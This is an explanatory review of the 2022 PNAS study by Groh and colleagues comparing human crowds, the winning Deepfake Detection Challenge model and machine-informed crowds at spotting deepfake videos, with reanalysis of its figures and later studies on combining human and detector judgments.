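# Deepfake video detection by human crowds and machine detectors: the 2022 PNAS study by Groh and colleagues

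## The videos, the model and the two experiments

A deepfake is a video in which a neural network has swapped or altered a person's face, or changed what the person appears to say. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) tested, with 15,016 online participants, whether ordinary people can tell deepfakes from real videos as well as the best detection software of the time. People and software were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. People who saw the software's prediction were more accurate overall, although wrong predictions often misled them.

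Three of the four authors worked at the MIT Media Lab, and Chaz Firestone worked at Johns Hopkins University. Video has long been among the strongest evidence that an event took place. Forensic analysts often check a file's metadata, but the deepfakes that worry people most tend to appear on social media without any, so analysts have to judge the picture itself. Most research on detecting deepfakes from the picture had focused on software. The contest that supplied the study's model and nearly all its videos banned entries with a human in the loop, so nobody knew how well people would do on the same clips, or whether people and software would do better together.

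### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

That contest was the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC), which Facebook, now Meta, ran in 2019 and 2020 with Microsoft, Amazon, the Partnership on AI and several universities. It offered $1 million in prizes. Facebook hired 3,426 actors who agreed to be filmed and have their faces altered by algorithms, whereas many earlier deepfake datasets used footage of people who had never agreed to appear in them. The actors talked on camera in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings, without professional lighting or makeup. According to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020), time and computing power ran short, and the finished dataset includes 960 of the actors. It contains 23,654 original clips and 104,500 deepfakes, each ten seconds long.

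Groh and colleagues count seven manipulation techniques. Two are versions of the deepfake autoencoder, which produced most of the fakes. An autoencoder compresses an image of a face and then rebuilds it. For a face swap, engineers train one encoder on images of two people and a separate decoder for each person. The encoder captures what the two faces have in common, such as pose and lighting, and each decoder reproduces one person's features. The engineers then encode a frame of person A and rebuild it with person B's decoder, which produces B's face in A's pose.

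Three more techniques (Neural Talking Heads, FSGAN and StyleGAN) rely on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The remaining two are a sharpening filter for already swapped faces and a method that morphs one face, frame by frame, onto the landmarks of another. Groh and colleagues list the morphing method as a neural network, apparently because they misread its label, "MM/NN". Dolhansky and colleagues describe it as matching nearest neighbours. They count eight techniques because they include voice swaps, which the contest did not treat as deepfakes.

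The videos vary a good deal in quality, partly because Facebook wanted to include some low-effort fakes. The dataset is divided into parts, and no actor appears in more than one.

| Part | Clips | Deepfakes | Actors | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 119,154 | 100,000 | 486 | Contestants trained on it; source of Experiment 1's videos |
| Public test set | 4,000 | 2,000 | 214 | Leaderboard during the contest; probable source of Experiment 2's videos |
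| Hidden test set | 10,000 | 5,000 | 260, in the half that Facebook filmed | Decided the prizes; the other half came from the internet |

The table says "probable" because the evidence about the source of the Experiment 2 videos conflicts. Groh and colleagues took them from what they call the holdout set, with 4,000 videos, half of them fake. That description fits the public test set, but they also give the winning model's accuracy on the holdout set as 65%, a figure that Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports for the 10,000 hidden clips. In both test sets, Facebook had altered about 79% of the clips by adding blur or noise, changing the frame rate, or overlaying "distractors" such as text, shapes and stray faces.

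All the DFDC clips in the study show unknown people saying uncontroversial things in nondescript places, so viewers can only look for something wrong with the face. Groh told Vitak, in *Are You Better Than a Machine at Spotting a Deepfake?*, that such clips mean "we're focusing on just the visual manipulations". This makes the comparison with software fairer, because the software has no knowledge of the world to draw on either. But it also removes much of what people would use outside an experiment, such as whether a famous politician speaks English, whether the voice is his, or whether he would ever say such a thing, so the researchers added a few videos of political leaders.

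### How the winning model works

Selim Seferbekov's entry narrowly finished first among 2,114 teams. The contest ranked entries by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability an entry gave to the correct answer, averaged over all videos. A lower score is better, confident mistakes raise it sharply, and an entry that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. Seferbekov scored 0.42798 and the runner-up 0.42842. Two other teams had led the preliminary standings until Facebook disqualified them over outside training data, according to Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020). Groh and colleagues call Seferbekov's entry the "leading model", which is fair enough, but several others were about as good.

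Seferbekov's own notes on the code appear in Ecosyste.ms' *A prize winning solution for DFDC challenge*. The program works through a video as follows:

1. It takes 32 frames and runs a face finder called MTCNN on them.
2. It cuts out each face with a margin of 30% on every side and resizes the cutout to 380 by 380 pixels.
3. EfficientNet-B7, an image-recognition network that had already learned from a large collection of ordinary photographs, encodes each cutout as a set of numerical features and outputs a probability that the face is fake.
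4. A rule merges the 32 probabilities into one. If at least 13 frames come out above 0.8, the program averages only those frames. If at least 29 come out below 0.2, it averages only those. Otherwise it averages all 32.
5. Several copies of the network go through the same steps, and the program combines their answers into the final probability.

Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay re-ran the entry for *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC* and counted seven copies, but Seferbekov's notes describe training five.

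The merging rule can give a very different result from a plain average. If 14 frames score 0.95 and 18 score 0.30, the average is 0.58, but the rule returns 0.95. That is sensible if a fake is detectable in only some of its frames. The rule also pushes the model's answers towards the extremes, and participants in Experiment 2 later saw those answers. Seferbekov adopted the rule because it improved a single smaller network's score on the public leaderboard from 0.25 to 0.22. If Experiment 2's videos did come from the public test set, the model's design had already benefited slightly from the clips on which it was then compared with people.

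The program analyzes each frame of a video separately, without comparing frames or using sound. Dolhansky and colleagues remark that the morphing method's fakes are obvious in motion but could fool a detector that works on single frames, such as the winning model.

Seferbekov altered the training images heavily so that the network would not rely on accidental details. The alterations included compression, noise, blur, colour changes, mirroring, rotations of up to 10 degrees and blanking out parts of faces. The network was therefore trained on incomplete faces, but none of the listed alterations turned faces upside down.

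### Experiment 1: two videos side by side

Groh and colleagues built a public website, Detect Fakes, where anyone could try to spot deepfakes. Groh told Vitak that press coverage and search results brought in about 1,000 people a month. In Experiment 1, 5,524 visitors completed 26,820 trials, about five each. A third of these visitors came from the United States.

Each trial was a two-alternative forced choice. The website played a deepfake beside the original video it was made from, in random left-right order, and the visitor picked the fake. The website then revealed the answer. A visitor guessing at random would be right half the time on average.

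The 56 pairs were not typical. Groh and colleagues trained their own detection network, ran it on the DFDC training set, and kept the 3,000 deepfakes (3%) that it confidently classified as real. They then drew 56 of these at random, excluding any with obvious, fast flickering in the face. The pairs were therefore hard for that network and lacked the easiest giveaway for people, but it is unclear how hard they would have been for the winning model. That model had learned from the training set, and the official test videos were not yet public, so the researchers compared people's scores on these pairs with the model's overall contest accuracy. The comparison is loose because people and the model judged different videos in different formats.

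Visitors could leave at any time, and the preregistered comparison covers only the 882 who saw at least ten pairs. People who stay for ten rounds may well be better at the task, or more motivated, than people who leave after two. Some trials also included randomized treatments, such as turning both videos upside down.

### Experiment 2: one video at a time

Experiment 2 showed participants one video at a time, because people outside a laboratory don't have the original for comparison. The researchers recruited 304 people through Prolific, a paid research platform, as a sample representative of the United States by age, ethnicity and sex. These recruits earned $7.28 an hour, with a 20% bonus for the top tenth of performers, and nearly all of them watched 20 videos. Another 9,188 people found the website by themselves and completed 67,647 trials, about seven each. The researchers had not expected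 so many visitors and had not preregistered an analysis for them, so the recruited group provides the planned test and the visitors provide a check on it.

The study used 50 randomly drawn DFDC videos, half real and half fake, plus four videos of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un, one real and one fake of each. Everyone first saw an attention check, a deepfake in which a man's face visibly morphs while he says that his face is not real. The analyses exclude anyone who missed it, and the main regressions cover 229 recruited and 7,563 non-recruited participants. Recruited participants also did a short writing exercise, which was meant to make some of them angry, and watched examples showing that a shape drifting across the screen does not make a video a deepfake. Half of the videos then appeared as they were, and the rest appeared upside down, with the face split and misaligned, or with a black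 bar over the eyes.

Participants answered with a slider that started in the middle, at "just as likely a DeepFake as not", and moved in one-percentage-point steps towards 100% confidence in either direction. After the first answer, the website showed the winning model's probability and let participants revise their answer.

Participants read in the instructions that half the videos were deepfakes. This is suitable for comparing accuracy, but they would not have that information elsewhere. Someone who has judged six videos in a row to be real has a reason to suspect the seventh. On an ordinary news feed, where deepfakes are rare, the same suspicion would mostly produce false alarms.

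Groh and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The accuracy score is the stated confidence if the answer is right and one minus that confidence if it is wrong, so "82% confidence this is a DeepFake" scores 0.82 if the video is fake and 0.18 if it is real. An answer counts as an accurate identification if its accuracy score is above 0.5, so a right answer counts the same at 51% confidence as at 99%, and a 50-50 answer counts as inaccurate.

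Participants can raise their expected accuracy score by overstating their confidence. A participant who is 70% sure and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but by reporting 100% the same participant can expect 0.70. Differences in average accuracy score can therefore partly reflect how readily people move the slider toward the extremes. The contest's log loss, by contrast, penalizes overstated confidence heavily.

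### Crowds, curves and bias

The crowd mean is the average of many participants' answers to one video, treated as a single judgment. If three people put the chance of a fake at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the crowd mean is 0.6 and the crowd's verdict is "fake", even though one of the three disagreed. In the study, between 945 and 1,168 non-recruited participants saw each DFDC video.

Whether a video is labelled fake depends on the threshold its score must exceed. An ROC curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real videos wrongly flagged as that threshold changes. Suppose two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real videos score 0.6 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags one fake and one real video. Lowering it to 0.3 flags both fakes and still only one real video, while raising it to 0.8 flags one fake and no real videos.

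The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes this as the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real video. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge who gave every fake 0.4 and every real video 0.2 would have a perfect AUC but miss every fake at the usual threshold of 0.5.

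Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell two things apart, from response bias, which is their tendency to favour one answer. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. On videos without obstructions, and excluding 50-50 answers, recruited participants caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 25% of the real videos. This gives a d′ of about 0.92, where zero would mean no ability to tell fakes from real videos.

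In the same counts, participants answered "real" 57% of the time although only half the videos were real, which is a response bias towards trusting what they saw. This bias lowers accuracy on fakes and raises it on real videos, without any change in what people can perceive.

A general leaning towards "real" cannot lower accuracy in Experiment 1, because viewers choose between two videos and one must be the fake. They also have two videos to judge from instead of one. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, an unbiased viewer with a d′ of 0.92 would get about 68% right in the single-video task and about 74% in the side-by-side task, before counting the help of seeing the matching original. People who are equally good at spotting deepfakes should therefore score higher in Experiment 1 than in Experiment 2.

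## Direct comparisons of people, crowds and detectors

In Experiment 1, 82% of the 882 visitors who judged at least ten pairs scored above 65%, the figure that Groh and colleagues used for the winning model. In half of the 56 pairs, more than 83% of participants identified the fake, and in only three pairs, fewer than half did. A majority vote would have been right on about 53 pairs, or 95%.

So most people can spot a face swap from 2020 when the original plays beside it. The study does not show whether they do this better than the model, which was never tested on these pairs. The model's 65% accuracy comes from single videos, which are harder to judge. Under standard signal detection assumptions, an unbiased judge who is right on 65% of single videos would be right on about 71% of pairs, and one who is right on 80%, as the model was in Experiment 2, would be right on about 88%.

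Ten pairs is also a short test. A person whose true accuracy is exactly 65% has about a 50% chance of getting seven or more right, which is enough to beat 65%.

The website revealed the answer after every pair of videos, but the researchers found no sign that people improved over their first ten pairs. In both experiments, accuracy fell by about one percentage point for every extra ten seconds people took to answer, probably because they spent longer on difficult videos.

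### The same 50 videos

Experiment 2 is the better comparison, since people and the model judged the same 50 DFDC videos.

| Judge | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Real videos recognised | Individuals who beat the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited individuals | 66% | 57% | 75% | 13% |
| Non-recruited individuals | 69% | 65% | 75% | 37% of those who saw fewer than ten videos |
| Non-recruited individuals who saw ten or more videos | 72% | – | – | 27% |
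| Crowd mean, recruited | 76% | 60% | 92% | – |
| Crowd mean, non-recruited | 80% | 60% | 100% | – |
| Crowd mean, non-recruited who saw ten or more videos | 86% | – | – | – |
| Winning model | 80% | 84% | 76% | – |

The model classified 40 of the 50 videos correctly (80%). With so few videos, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, which includes all three crowd means. The model and the recruited crowd disagreed on 18 videos, and the model was right on ten of them, which is no evidence that either is better.

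Luck affects individual scores too. Visitors who saw fewer than ten videos beat the model more often than those who saw more, as one would expect, because someone who watches only three videos can score 100% by getting those three right. If all recruited participants had the same 66% chance of being right on each of their 20 or so videos, about 5% would score above 80%. In fact 13% did, so some people are probably better at this than others, but some of the 13% were probably lucky.

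### Missed fakes and false alarms

Averaging helps because different people's errors tend to cancel out, but it can't cancel a mistake that most people share. The recruited crowd's mean is based on about 85 answers per video, and the non-recruited crowd's on about 1,000. Each crowd missed ten of the 25 fakes, and nine of those videos were the same for both crowds.

Most of these misses were narrow and came from the crowds' leaning towards "real". If the threshold for calling a video fake drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the recruited crowd gets 43 videos right instead of 38, and the non-recruited crowd gets 44 instead of 40. These figures slightly overstate the crowds' accuracy, because the lower threshold was chosen after seeing the answers. Still, the crowds ranked the videos well. The recruited crowd had an AUC of 0.936 against the model's 0.957, and which did better depended on how many false alarms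 one would accept. People also had some idea of when they were right, as their medium- and high-confidence answers separated fakes from real videos much better than their low-confidence ones.

Recruited participants became 0.9% more likely to call any video a deepfake with each further video they saw. By the end of the session, they were about 18% better at identifying fakes and 18% worse at identifying real videos, and their overall accuracy had not changed. They knew that half the videos were fake, and may have been correcting for having flagged too few earlier.

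False alarms matter more when fakes are rare. To estimate how a detector would perform on ordinary traffic, Dolhansky and colleagues suggest counting each false alarm many times, using a weight of 100 as an example. In Experiment 2, the model caught 21 fakes and wrongly flagged one real video. With that weight, only 17% of the videos it flagged would be fakes (21 out of 121). The non-recruited crowd flagged no real videos, but 25 real videos are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low enough for ordinary traffic.

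### Why the model scored 65% in one place and 80% in another

The two figures come from different material. Dolhansky and colleagues report that the model's log loss on the hidden test set was 0.198 for the half that Facebook had filmed and 0.661 for the half taken from the internet. The second score is barely better than the score from answering 0.5 every time. Facebook never released the internet clips, so the 50 videos in Experiment 2 must be ones that Facebook filmed, whichever test set they came from.

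A third figure, 82.56%, often appears beside these two. Neowin's *Facebook announces the results of its Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2020) credits it to Seferbekov's model on the public test set. According to Meta, the figure belongs to the model that ranked first on the public leaderboard, where Seferbekov's ranked fourth.

The 65% may not be the percentage of correct verdicts. When Trabelsi and colleagues re-ran the winning model on the 5,000 filmed clips from the hidden set, it classified 92.68% correctly. For its overall accuracy to be 65%, it would have to classify only 38% of the internet clips correctly, which is well below chance and hard to reconcile with its log loss on those clips. Neowin calls the 65% "average precision", which is a different measure.

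On this evidence, the model's 80% accuracy is surprisingly low. At the re-run's accuracy, it should have classified about 46 of the 50 videos correctly instead of 40.

A likely explanation is that the model never analyzed seven of the 50 videos. The per-video scores that Groh and colleagues published show that only three of its ten failures were wrong verdicts. It gave the other seven videos, two fakes and five real ones, a score of 0.50, which the researchers counted as a failure. Seferbekov's code returns exactly 0.5 by default when it finds no face in a video or when processing fails. An average over many frames and several networks would rarely be 0.50 by chance, let alone seven times in 50. On the remaining 43 videos the model was right 40 times, or 93%, with a log loss of about 0.19, almost exactly matching the 92.68% and 0.196 from the re-run.

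That changes the comparison with people in several ways:

- If the model had done as well on the seven as on the rest, it would have been right on 46 or 47 videos, more than any of the crowds.
- The model and the recruited participants seem equally good at recognising real videos (76% and 75%), but five of the model's six failures on real videos were 0.50s. It called one real video in 25 a fake, whereas participants did so a quarter of the time.
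- Six of the eight videos on which the recruited crowd was right and the model was not were 0.50s. Only two videos remain on which people saw something that the model got wrong.

The paper also seems to score 50-50 answers more leniently for people than for the model. The 69% it reports for non-recruited participants matches the counts in its supplement only without their 50-50 answers. Counting those answers as wrong, as the paper's rule requires, gives 65%. Alternatively, leaving out the model's 50-50 answers too would raise its score to 93%.

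The seven still reasonably count as failures in one sense, since a moderator who gets no verdict still has to decide about the video. But failing to find a face is a different weakness from failing to recognise a fake, and is probably easier to fix.

### Which videos were hard

The researchers labelled seven features of the 50 videos by hand and looked at how accuracy varied with each. Fourteen videos were blurry, grainy or dark. The model and the non-recruited crowd each got ten of these right, and the recruited crowd got eight. Groh and colleagues conclude that the model does slightly better on poor footage, but it beat only the recruited crowd, and by two videos. On the other 36 videos, they report 30 right for the model, 29 for the recruited crowd and 32 for the non-recruited crowd. These counts give totals of 37 right for the recruited crowd and 42 for the non-recruited crowd, slightly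 different from the 38 and 40 implied by their overall accuracy.

When a face flickered, recruited participants were 24 percentage points more accurate at spotting fakes, and the model was 17 points more accurate. Floating shapes and text made people more suspicious of all videos, even though they had been warned about such distractions. Their accuracy rose by 11 points on fakes and fell by 3.5 points on real videos.

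Recruited participants did about 8 points better on videos of two people than on videos of one, while the model did 22 points worse on real videos of two people than on real videos of one. The researchers take this as a sign that the model performs poorly on unfamiliar scenes. The model's drop has a p-value of 0.024, which is not significant after correcting for seven comparisons, and the paper doesn't give the number of two-person videos. Some of the drop may also come from the model's scores of 0.50, five of which were on real videos.

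Twelve videos included someone with dark skin. Recruited participants were 9 percentage points less accurate on these and the model 12 points less, but only the participants' drop was statistically significant, because there were thousands of human answers and only one model score per video. The participants' small p-value shows that people reliably found these particular videos harder. Another dozen might give a different result, because lighting, the manipulation method and image quality also vary between videos.

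### The political leaders

The model performed badly on the deepfakes from outside the DFDC. It gave the fake Kim Jong-un video a 2% chance of being fake, the fake Vladimir Putin video 8%, and the attention-check video 1%. Among recruited participants, 56% correctly identified the Kim deepfake and 70% the Putin deepfake. The model correctly classified the real videos of both leaders, though only narrowly for Kim.

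Groh and colleagues report that 60% of recruited participants beat the model on these four videos, as did 68% of the non-recruited participants who had seen at least ten videos. But recruited participants each watched about 20 of the 54 videos, so a typical score covers only one or two of the leader videos.

People could draw on what they knew about the two leaders. The model had learned from videos with whole faces replaced, while these fakes altered the mouth to fit new words. The researchers suggest both explanations, but two fakes are not enough to distinguish between them. They also conclude that teams of people would probably moderate video misinformation more accurately than the best algorithm of the time. The model's confident errors are a good reason not to rely on it alone, but two political fakes are weak evidence for a claim about moderation in general.

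### Later tests of people and detectors

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found broadly similar human accuracy in *Is this real?*, which showed 70 DFDC clips, half of them fake, to 1,901 students. The students correctly identified 75% of the real videos and 50% of the fakes, compared with 75% and 57% for the recruited participants in 2022. The students' overall accuracy was 63%. The newer study used only well-lit clips of one person facing the camera, so poor footage can't be the main reason people miss fakes.

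The same students easily beat two detection programs, which scored 49% and 39%. The better one called 86% of the real videos fake. But the researchers had deliberately chosen programs that had not been trained on DFDC videos. The winning model, which had been trained on them, was right on about 93% of similar clips. Whether people or detectors do better depends largely on whether the detector was trained on similar material. In a separate test with still images of faces, the students were close to chance (an average AUC of 0.53), while a suitable detector got 97% right.

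In *Warning*, a 2023 study of fake speech, individual listeners had an AUC of about 0.74 to 0.76, and averaging their answers raised it to about 0.95. Detectors had a perfect AUC on recordings that matched their training data, but it fell to 0.25 on unfamiliar recordings, meaning they tended to rate real speech as more suspicious than fake speech.

Detectors also differ in how well they work on new videos. Trabelsi and colleagues found that on 2,000 videos from another dataset, the winning model's accuracy fell to 75%, while the contest's fourth-place entry scored 92%. The winning model's failures on unfamiliar videos are therefore a poor guide to how other detectors would perform, even those from 2020.

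*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) weakens the case for crowds. The researchers collected ten paid judgments on each of 96 videos, half from AV-Deepfake1M and half from the Trusted Media Challenge, both newer datasets. Three quarters of the videos were fakes, some with only the sound altered. The majority wrongly flagged one of the 12 real videos from each dataset, but caught only 10 of the 36 fakes from AV-Deepfake1M and 20 of the 36 from the Trusted Media Challenge.

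In both sets the majority did worse than the average individual. On AV-Deepfake1M, 53% of single judgments were right, against 44% of majority verdicts. If most viewers take a fake for real, the majority verdict is wrong even though some viewers judged correctly. The researchers also counted ties as "real", which lowered the majority's accuracy further. The crowds in the 2022 study did better than their members because, for most of the videos, most people judged correctly.

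All these participants knew they were looking for fakes. Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Misinformation*, told 2,016 people that they would be rating how speakers communicate, and showed each person two clips from an early release of the DFDC. The researchers explained what deepfakes are only after the viewing, and then asked whether the clips had been real. Accuracy was 51%, about what guessing would give. Lovato and colleagues compare this with the accuracy of Groh and colleagues' primed participants, but they did not randomly assign viewers to be warned or not. Their participants also saw different clips and had to answer from memory, so the lack of warning may explain only part of the gap.

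The quality of the fake can matter even more. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Korshunov and Marcel in which people detected 71% of easy video deepfakes but only 25% of very difficult ones. Soprano and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Groh and other colleagues in which people identified fake political speeches better with sound and picture than from text alone, but still found highly realistic synthetic voices hard to detect. The video experiments described here all used altered recordings of real people, so their scores may not apply to video that a model generates from scratch.

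## People and detectors working together

Participants in Experiment 2 typically spent 22 seconds on their first answer to a video and 3 seconds deciding whether to revise it after seeing the winning model's probability. They changed their confidence in 24% of trials, and in 12% of all trials the change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Recruited participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. If the 12% also applies to them, about 9 or 10 of every 100 answers went from wrong to right, and 2 or 3 went from right to wrong.

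### Good and bad advice

The model's advice helped participants when the model was right, but not when it was wrong. Their accuracy scores rose by an average of 10.4% on the 40 DFDC videos that the model classified correctly and fell by 2.7% on the other ten.

The 2.7% understates the harm that wrong advice did, because the model scored seven of the ten videos at 0.50, which is hardly advice at all. Even these neutral scores seem to have done some harm. Groh and colleagues report that the model misled participants on eight of the ten videos, so at least five of the declines followed a score of 0.50. Participants may have thought this score meant the video was a close call and moved their answers towards the middle, when the model had most likely failed to find a face. A message that the model had no result might have prevented this.

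The largest fall in accuracy on a DFDC video was 18%, on a very blurry deepfake that the model rated as probably real. (The paper's text gives the model's score as 28%, but its table gives 23%.) Falls were similar for the two deepfakes of political leaders, on which the model was confidently wrong. The share of participants who identified the Kim Jong-un deepfake dropped from 56% to 34% after they saw the model's estimate of a 2% chance that it was fake. For the Vladimir Putin deepfake, the share dropped from 70% to 55%. A majority vote would have identified both deepfakes before participants saw the model's predictions, but only the Putin one afterwards.

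### Better than either alone?

According to the paper's abstract, participants who had the model's prediction were "more accurate than either alone". This is true of them as a crowd, since the average of their revised answers (the machine-informed crowd) had an ROC curve above those of the model (AUC 0.957) and the recruited crowd before it saw the model's predictions (0.936). The margin is uncertain because, with 25 fake and 25 real videos, a single video moves the curve by four percentage points.

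Individual participants who saw the model's prediction were less accurate than the model alone, contrary to the study's claim that they were more accurate. They were right 73% of the time, while the model was right on 80% of the same videos. The model's accuracy in the contest was only 65%, but that figure shouldn't be compared with the participants' 73% because the contest's videos were harder.

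Participants could have gained much more from the model. If they had adopted its answer on the 43 videos where it scored above or below 0.50, and kept their own on the seven where it scored 0.50, they would have been right about 90% of the time, judging by the paper's per-video scores. But they would have been wrong about both deepfakes of political leaders, so some reluctance to follow the model was reasonable.

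### Would a second look have been enough?

Experiment 2 had no group that could revise answers without seeing the model's score. People sometimes improve an answer just by reconsidering it, so some of the rise in accuracy from 66% to 73% could have come from that. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, object that the study had only a treatment condition, and so no estimate of how people perform without the intervention. However, participants' first answers do provide such an estimate.

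The pattern of the revisions partly answers the objection that reconsidering alone caused the gains. Reconsidering alone would not explain why answers improved where the model was right and got worse where it failed. People found the videos that the model failed about as hard as the others. In the per-video table, recruited participants' average accuracy score before advice was 0.66 on the ten videos that the model failed and 0.65 on the other 40.

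The model's advice clearly changed people's answers, but the size of its effect is less certain. If reconsidering alone would have raised accuracy by two points on every video, for example, then good advice raised it by 8.4 points and bad advice lowered it by 4.7. The 13.1-point gap between videos the model got right and those it got wrong would stay the same.

Groh and colleagues reported whether a detector's wrong predictions help or hinder people, and the clearest example is the deepfakes of political leaders. Bray and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that nobody had examined this question.

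### Averaging instead of advising

Another way to combine people and software is to average their judgments, without showing people the software's answer. Groh and colleagues did not report this average, but it can be calculated from their per-video table. An equally weighted average of the recruited crowd's mean judgment and the model's score is correct on 45 of the 50 videos, compared with 38 for the crowd alone and 40 for the model alone.

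Two deepfakes show how this works:

| Video | Crowd's probability of a fake | Model's probability | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5843 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.66 | Rescued: the crowd alone would have missed it |
| 6153 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.485 | Lost: the crowd alone would have caught it |

Averaging the crowd's and the model's predictions corrects the answer on nine videos that the crowd got wrong, but gives the wrong answer on two that it got right. Nearly all of the nine are fakes that the crowd judged slightly more likely to be real, and that the model rated as fake with enough confidence to change the answer.

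The gain over the model is less impressive than it looks, because it comes entirely from the seven videos that the model scored at 0.50. On those videos, the crowd's opinion determines the average's answer, which is right six times. On the other 43, the average is right 39 times and the model 40 times. Treating a score of 0.50 as "real" would also get 45 of the 50 videos right using the model alone, because five of the seven happened to be real.

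Using the mean of the larger, non-recruited crowd instead of the recruited crowd's mean helps a little, and the average then gets 47 videos right, including 41 of the 43. These differences are too small to show that averaging beats a working model on this kind of video.

Averaging the crowd's and the model's scores also fails on the leader deepfakes. The crowd rated both videos as more likely fake than real, but the model's near-zero scores pull the average down to about 0.28 for Kim and 0.41 for Putin. Equal weighting works badly when a detector gives extreme scores to kinds of video it was not trained on.

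### A second person as tie-breaker

Collecting answers from 85 people for each video is expensive. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a method that needs at most two:

1. One person and the model judge the video independently.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

At least one person therefore approves every final decision, which matters where the law or an organisation's own rules require human responsibility.

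If each person is right with probability h and the model with probability m, and their errors are independent, the method is right with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the model are both right. The second covers cases where the model is wrong and both people are right, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the model and the second person are right. With Experiment 2's accuracies of 0.66 for people and 0.80 for the model, the terms are 0.528, 0.087 and 0.180, which add up to about 79%. A majority vote of three people would be right 73% of the time.

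With these accuracies, the method would also need fewer people, averaging 1.4 per video. A three-person vote would average 2.4, even if the third person voted only when the first two disagreed.

The method's 79% accuracy is still slightly below the model's own 80%. The method overrules the model only when both people disagree with it, which helps only if two people who agree are more reliable than the model. If two people are each right 66% of the time, they are right 79% of the time when they agree (0.66² ÷ (0.66² + 0.34²)). The method would therefore improve on a model only if that model were less than 79% accurate.

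Berger and colleagues tested the tie-breaker method on Groh and colleagues' data, using 1,347 judgments by 132 recruited participants in the control conditions. The judgments covered all 54 videos, including those of the political leaders. For each video, the researchers applied the method to every possible pair of participants. It was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than three-person votes (95% interval 3.5 to 12.6), and it was also more accurate than votes of 15 people.

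The method did not beat the model alone on the deepfakes or on the researchers' five other datasets, which covered skin cancer, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. On the deepfakes, the shortfall probably has to do with the scores of 0.50. The method needs a yes-or-no answer from the model, so the researchers tried every possible cut-off and used the one that made the method most accurate. With a cut-off just above 0.50, the model classifies 45 of the 50 DFDC videos correctly. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives only 84%. Choosing the cut-off on the same data used to test the method could also have inflated its accuracy, but it still beat human votes when the researchers chose the cut-off on some videos and tested it on others.

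Shared mistakes limit this method, as they limit crowds. After the researchers corrected for chance agreement, people in the deepfake data agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the model.

Raising the model's adjustable cut-off makes the model label more videos real, and the method then calls those videos fake only if both people do. A moderator who worries about false alarms could choose a high cut-off, while an investigator who must not miss a fake could choose a low one.

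### Newer fakes and 95 detectors

The 2022 study tested one model and took nearly all its videos from one source. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors on two datasets of 1,000 videos each, half of them fake. One dataset, DF40, consists of YouTube footage in which people mostly face the camera. For the other, CharadesDF, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing everyday things such as drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers swapped the faces with publicly available tools.

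One hundred people rated each dataset, and each person watched 60 videos, giving about six ratings per video. The researchers combined these ratings, giving more weight to people who had done well on other videos, and did the same for the detectors. The hybrid score was the average of the human crowd's score and the detectors' combined score. Nobody saw a detector's answer, so the experiment tests the effect of combining human and machine scores, not of showing people a detector's answer before they decide.

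| Judge | DF40 accuracy | CharadesDF accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Individual detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Human crowd | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| All detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Hybrid | 94.1% | 92.4% |

On DF40, people and detectors were about equally accurate as groups, and combining them raised accuracy by five percentage points over the human crowd alone. On CharadesDF, the detectors were little better than chance, and adding them to the human crowd did not improve accuracy. The title is therefore a little misleading, since CharadesDF has the lower-quality videos. The weak detectors did almost no harm, probably because their combined scores rarely favored the wrong answer strongly, so the people's judgments decided the result.

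The hybrid reduced confident mistakes, which the researchers define as scores more than 0.7 away from the truth. The human crowd made such mistakes on 1.9% of DF40 videos and 1.0% of CharadesDF videos, and the hybrid made none. Averaging two scores pulls extreme ones towards the middle, which explains some of the reduction.

Postiglione and colleagues also stress that the crowd and the combined detectors never made a confident mistake on the same video. But such mistakes were so rare that one would expect no overlap even if they were unrelated. On DF40, the crowd made 19 and the detectors made one; on CharadesDF, the crowd made eight and the detectors made seven. The direction of the mistakes is more informative. The crowd mostly mistook fakes for real videos, while all eight of the detectors' confident mistakes were real videos that they flagged as fake.

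People's confidence was a better guide than the detectors' to whether their answers were right. On DF40, people's average confidence was 0.87 when they were right and 0.74 when they were wrong, compared with 0.85 and 0.81 for the detectors. This is a reason to be wary of expecting people to judge from a detector's probability alone how far to trust it.

### The wider record of human–AI combinations

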